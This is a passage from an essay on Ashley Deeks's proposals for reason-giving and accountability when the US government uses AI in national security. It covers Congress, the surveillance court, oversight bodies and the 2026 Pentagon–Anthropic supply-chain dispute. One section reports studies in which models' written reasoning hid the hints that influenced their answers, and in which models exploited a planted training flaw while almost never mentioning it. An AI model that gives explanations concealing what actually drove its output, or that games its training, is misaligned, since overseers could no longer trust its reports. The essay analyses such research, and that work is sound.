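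Pamuk also objects that the same result may have many counterfactuals, and whoever selects one influences what the recipient does next. She is writing about people who want to reverse a decision, such as parents trying to keep their children, but the problem could be worse in a secret court, where the government would choose which counterfactual to show the judge. Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system to the public by standards that citizens have set politically. That would suit the committee in the example, but the man under surveillance also needs someone to examine the case against him.

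### When an AI system explains itself

Deeks's 2020 worry about officials whose stated reasons are not their real ones also applies to AI systems that can write out reasons for their answers. She told Rozenshtein that a system's explanation may make sense to people and still be made up.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit a planted flaw in their training and did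 so on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six test environments, they mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints, by asking pairs of opposite questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, which suggests that the arguments justified an answer the model was already biased toward. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

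The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ so much partly because the studies tested for different failures. Anyone can spot contradictory answers by asking both questions, but a hidden influence is harder to find, and the first study could detect it only because the researchers had put it there. Both studies used early-2025 models, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer ones. For national security, the method matters more than the percentages. Reading an explanation is not enough to find out whether it is accurate, because that requires changing the inputs and watching what happens.

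A false explanation from an AI system may also constrain later decisions less than one from a person. Even an insincere reason can bind the official who gave it, but an AI system's stated reason does not bind the system. It may give a different reason in the next similar case, and nobody will notice unless they compare the two.

### People are opaque too

Rozenshtein argued that Deeks's comparison may be unfair to AI because people also invent reasons after the fact, often without realizing it. A government lawyer can train a human targeter, he said, but cannot know what that person is really thinking, whereas engineers can train an AI system much more directly and keep improving it. He added that too much caution also does harm. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them after one bad accident could lead to more deaths.

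Deeks called it reasonable to argue, as the US government does, that AI might eventually follow the laws of war better than tired or grieving soldiers. But she pointed out that Congress can question a cabinet secretary, keep asking when the answers seem unreasonable and gradually get closer to the truth, which is harder to do with an AI system.

The strongest argument on Rozenshtein's side is that AI could make some decisions easier to examine than they are now. An agency can have software judge the same case a thousand times, changing one fact each time, and keep a record of every input and output. It can't do this with an analyst, who would remember the earlier attempts. Such tests could reveal a bias that an analyst would never admit to, or even know about.

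The value of testing an opaque system depends on who runs the tests. A university researcher can test a public model, but only people with clearance and access can test a classified one, and they may work for the agency that wants to use it. The FBI's surveillance files were useful because the inspector general, who was outside the FBI, could check them. Someone outside the agency would likewise need to check the test records. Even good test results would mostly give a reason to trust the system, and the agency would still have to justify acting against a particular person.

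### What the surveillance court might ask

The FISC is a natural place to demand the government's reason for acting against a particular person. Deeks told Rozenshtein that she does not expect much from courts in general, but that FISC judges know surveillance well. If the government said AI tools had helped it establish probable cause, she could imagine the court asking it to "say more".

Deeks goes further in her book, according to Patel, and suggests that the court would require information about a system's training data, its parameters (the internal settings it learned) and its error rates. Patel, who co-directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, is not sure it would, but she notes that Congress could require the government to provide this information with each application. She also points out that much surveillance takes place without a judge reviewing each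 target. Under a program known as Section 702, the government targeted nearly 300,000 foreigners abroad in 2024 without individual court orders, and the FISC reviewed only the general rules.

Patel's doubt seems justified. A judge can ask about an AI system only if the application reveals that the government used one, and in the Carter Page case the FBI left out facts that were much easier to explain. Deeks's list would not be enough either. A judge could learn little from millions of parameters. Error rates would help, but to work out that only 2% of flagged people were threats in the screening example, the judge would also need to know how many people the agency had screened and roughly how many threats it expected to find among them. Asking for these numbers takes no technical training, but someone has to think of it.

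### From better decisions to democratic accountability

Deeks also gives reasons a different purpose in each work. In the Yale article, she mainly wanted them to improve decisions inside the government. In the book, whose subtitle refers to "the struggle for democratic accountability", she asks how anyone can hold the Executive accountable for its use of AI in national security. Justifying decisions is now one of four "public law values" she wants to protect, along with legality, competence and accountability.

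"Secret Reason-Giving" found that secret reasons are weakest at providing accountability. A careful memorandum about an AI system can improve a decision even if it never leaves the agency, since writing it may lead an official to notice that 98% of the people on a list are harmless. But to hold that official accountable, someone outside the agency must be able to get the memorandum, understand what the system contributed to the decision, and act on what they learn.

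## What Deeks would require of government, and how the proposals stand up

Deeks's 2020 proposals were meant to make officials write down their reasons for secret decisions and show those reasons to someone who might object. The proposals in her 2025 book deal with AI, and several would require something other than giving reasons.

### Getting reasons onto paper

Deeks put most of her hope in Congress. She wanted it to write reason-giving requirements into more national security statutes, especially for decisions that officials might make hastily, that would be controversial, or that could have either good or improper motives. When the government uses classified evidence against someone's liberty or property, Congress could specify how detailed its private explanation to the judge must be. Committees could also demand specific reasons in classified briefings, even when no statute requires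 the briefings. And Congress could order agencies to review certain decisions for declassification, which would make it harder for officials to ignore how future readers might judge their reasons.

Deeks expected even a few more demands for reasons from Congress to have "something of a multiplier effect". Officials who cannot predict which decisions Congress will ask about have a motive to prepare reasons for all of them. But the committees would have to read what they received. She warned that if only some committees asked hard questions, an unwilling administration might arrange its activities to fall under the others.

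Deeks expected less from the courts. Congress could tell judges to defer less to the Executive, or make national security agencies invite public comment on some of their rules. Judges could also adopt "hard look" review on their own, checking that an agency had examined the problem and had logical reasons for its choice. She thought that a President would probably block the legislation and that judges were unlikely to become more assertive without prompting.

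Her other proposals need only a willing President. The President could issue a directive on when officials must give reasons and in how much detail, shorten declassification deadlines, or require a public summary when the full reasons are secret, as one rule on nuclear information already does. Agency heads could tell their lawyers to act as reason-giving "watchdogs" and insist on persuasive reasons in the memoranda they review. The interrogation memos are an awkward precedent for that last idea, since government lawyers wrote them. A later President could quietly drop any of these measures, which is why Deeks saw an advantage in statutes.

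### What the book asks for

Patel lists the book's main proposals in her review. They differ in how much explanation they would require.

| Proposal | What it would demand |
|---|---|
| Framework statute for high-risk national-security AI | Limits and procedures; reasons only if Congress includes them |
| Reports modeled on covert action | Information, and reasons if Congress copies the written finding |
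| Notification modeled on the War Powers Resolution | Information, and some reasons if Congress copies the original |
| Ban on AI in nuclear command and control | No reasons; it forbids a use |
| Joint congressional committee on AI | No reasons by itself; it creates an audience for them |
| Expert oversight board | No reasons by itself; it creates an audience for them |
| Public explanation of intended uses | Reasons for a policy, but not for particular decisions |

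The War Powers Resolution requires the President to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to state the circumstances that made this necessary and the legal authority for it. A rule modeled closely on it would therefore make the government give some reasons, but one modeled on the covert-action rules might produce fewer than Deeks would like, because those mostly require reasons for the secrecy.

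Only the last proposal in the table, which Deeks calls "radical transparency", would plainly require the government to give reasons. Under it, the military would tell the public why it uses AI in its decisions and how it keeps predictive algorithms within international law. It might also explain how it tests its data and trains people not to defer to the AI.

A less prominent idea, from Deeks's 2024 Just Security essay, is closer to the 2020 article. She suggested that officials from several agencies review high-risk AI tools together, following the procedures that Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. But Obama's procedures covered each person an agency nominated, while hers would cover tools, and approving a tool once is very different from approving each use of it.

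### Patel's objections

Patel thinks that reporting to Congress would improve on current practice, but doubts that the notification rules it would be modeled on suit AI. Those rules are designed for distinct events, such as a covert operation or a deployment of troops. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously, and Congress would have to decide which of its outputs or failures count as events. Patel also asks what legislators would need to see. They could request training data, an inventory of systems, case studies or simulations, but they and their staff might not be able to evaluate any of it.

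Deeks's earlier essay partly answers both points. The reporting models it lists include annual reports on foreign intelligence surveillance and notices of changes to the legal framework for using force, neither of which depends on a single event. Congress could similarly require a report when an agency first uses a system, changes its purpose or gives it more autonomy. On expertise, Deeks wanted the joint committee to have a permanent staff and serve as an "in-house think tank". Staff can learn how to question an error rate, but legislators must also want to ask such questions. Patel notes that Deeks herself worries they may not, because both parties see AI as vital to competition with China.

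Patel is also pessimistic about radical transparency, since secretive agencies could satisfy it with boilerplate. She would add more specific disclosures, such as public summaries of agencies' AI inventories. The government has already released redacted FISC opinions about surveillance programs it had long kept hidden, and Patel takes this as evidence that it could disclose more about AI too. Boilerplate is the same problem as the "multiple choice" reasons Deeks criticized in 2020, and requiring particular facts is probably the best defense against it.

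In the review, Patel also asks what Deeks thinks of the rules the Executive has made for itself. The example is the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define "appropriate". An official could cite that phrase to support many different arrangements.

### What two presidents ordered

In October 2024 President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. According to Patel, it requires agencies to compile annual inventories of national-security AI systems with a high impact on rights or safety, but does not require them to publish the inventories. AI oversight staff must report to their agency heads each year and release unclassified versions of the reports as far as practicable. The memorandum also gives substantial duties to privacy and civil liberties offices, which Patel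 says have historically lacked the access and resources to do their jobs. An agency could do all this without explaining any particular decision, but the inventories would still help overseers who need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it.

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 put more weight on speed. Ondrejka (2026) explains in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that the memorandum commits the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". It also calls for standard methods of validating AI systems and for a national-security test range, if Congress provides the money. Ondrejka, an executive at a company that sells planning software to the military, supports both aims and mentions no duty to give reasons for particular decisions, though the article is mainly about access to tools.

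Congress has asked for reasons in one narrow area, autonomous weapons. A 2023 law gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to notify the defense committees of any change to the autonomous weapons directive and explain why it was made, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A later law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. As of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the Defense Department's use of AI models or their reliability.

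### The overseers inside government

Reports and inventories are of little use if nobody independent reads them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. The dismissal emails cited "changing priorities". That September Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because the President could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

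This is discouraging for Deeks's 2020 program. Congress had followed her recommendation and required specific written reasons for a decision that a President might make for improper motives. The President did not supply them, and the officials still lost their jobs.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body with access to classified information, is a possible model for the expert board in Deeks's book. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member and no quorum. In July 2025, Patel wrote that the administration was making sweeping cuts to oversight staff and budgets. She urged Congress to set minimum staffing levels and let overseers report directly to its committees. A new AI board would need similar protection, and its members would probably need protection from removal.

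### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a law requires officials to justify a national security decision to Congress. The dispute was about the choice of a supplier, so it cannot show whether officials can explain a decision that an AI system helped them make. But it is an unusual chance to compare the reasons Congress demanded with the reasons it received.

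US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth said he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

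Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. One, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to determine in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Secretary must also tell congressional committees which other measures he considered and why they would not work. This closely resembles what Deeks proposed in 2020.

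According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary of the department. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, that its terms amounted to an operational veto, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. He also cited an occasion when the company's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Hegseth told congressional committees in six identical letters that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he discussed none, and Congress did not ask for more.

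The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment. Michael, who ran research and engineering and was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The process therefore lacked the skeptical colleague that Deeks's account of internal reason-giving depends on.

### Two courts read the reasons

On August 27 the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She applied the *State Farm* test and found the government's explanation implausible and contrary to the evidence. She noted that Michael had dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract and said they were "very close". The justification also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might shut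 Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. Lin concluded that officials had written the reasons to support a decision already made, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, passed in 2018. It upheld the designation two to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", but the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that this did not require a bad motive. It also held that Anthropic's lack of access to models already in use did not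 matter, because the department would need new versions and the company shapes each one through training. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every contractor's every use of Claude.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. But the judges also differed in how much explanation they expected. Lin wanted evidence that officials had considered other measures, while the majority was satisfied that considering them in detail would have taken time and money. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, because Anthropic later received the supporting materials, replied and was denied reconsideration. Deeks's multiplier effect depends on officials expecting someone to demand good reasons before they act, and letting them explain afterwards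 weakens that expectation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

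Deeks treats AI's opacity as an obstacle to giving reasons, but in this dispute Michael used it as a reason to exclude Claude, warning that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, also raised the model's unpredictability at the May hearing in Washington, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. But if opacity justified excluding Claude, it would also count against rival models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government argued that Anthropic was different because officials did not trust the company. Distrust may be a legitimate reason to choose another supplier, but it is much harder for a judge to test than a claim about software.

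### Companies as a check

In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks argued that technology companies, states and foreign allies can check secret government action. These groups have expertise or control things the Executive needs, and unlike leakers they can object without revealing secrets. Deeks added that the check works only while the Executive needs their cooperation. Patel doubted that AI companies would restrain the government at all, because they were pressing it to adopt AI and might misrepresent their systems or refuse to share data about them.

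Patel's prediction was too sweeping, because Anthropic did try to restrain the government. But Anthropic had little power to enforce its limits, because it could not see the department's prompts to Claude and its restrictions existed only in a contract. When Anthropic questioned one use of Claude, officials cited the question as evidence that the company was unreliable, although Amodei had told them that Anthropic did not object to that use.

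The government also found other suppliers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. OpenAI has said that its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but the scope of that ban depends on what counts as surveillance, and the government does not apply the term to the records of Americans' movements and communications that it buys from data brokers.

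The episode mostly confirms Deeks's caveat about cooperation. The government still depended on Anthropic to some degree, since the department gave itself six months to remove Claude and other agencies were soon discussing a newer Anthropic model. The company's most effective check was its lawsuit, which brought out documents that the department had not shown it before. A company can sue if it knows the government has acted against it and can afford lawyers, but the target of a secret surveillance program usually has neither the knowledge nor the money.

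### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case does not depend on the quality of its paperwork. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said such decisions belonged to the President and the American people. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. The D.C. Circuit majority called the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail "deeply sobering", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

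This rests on a democratic principle. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company with worse values could use the same power to obstruct a policy that voters support. Rozenshtein (2026) accepted the point in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* a week before the designation, even though he thought the threat against Anthropic was disproportionate and probably unlawful. He argued that the public would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. A future President should likewise be able to drop an AI company that refused to support civil rights enforcement.

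But the principle supports legislation more than it supports leaving the limits to a Secretary. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to decide which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must or must not build into them, because a contract term disappears when the government changes suppliers. "Lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds where the law predates the technology. Deeks's framework statute would let elected representatives set the limits, and Congress could add a duty to explain particular decisions. The six letters suggest that Congress should also specify who will check the explanations and what happens if officials leave them out.
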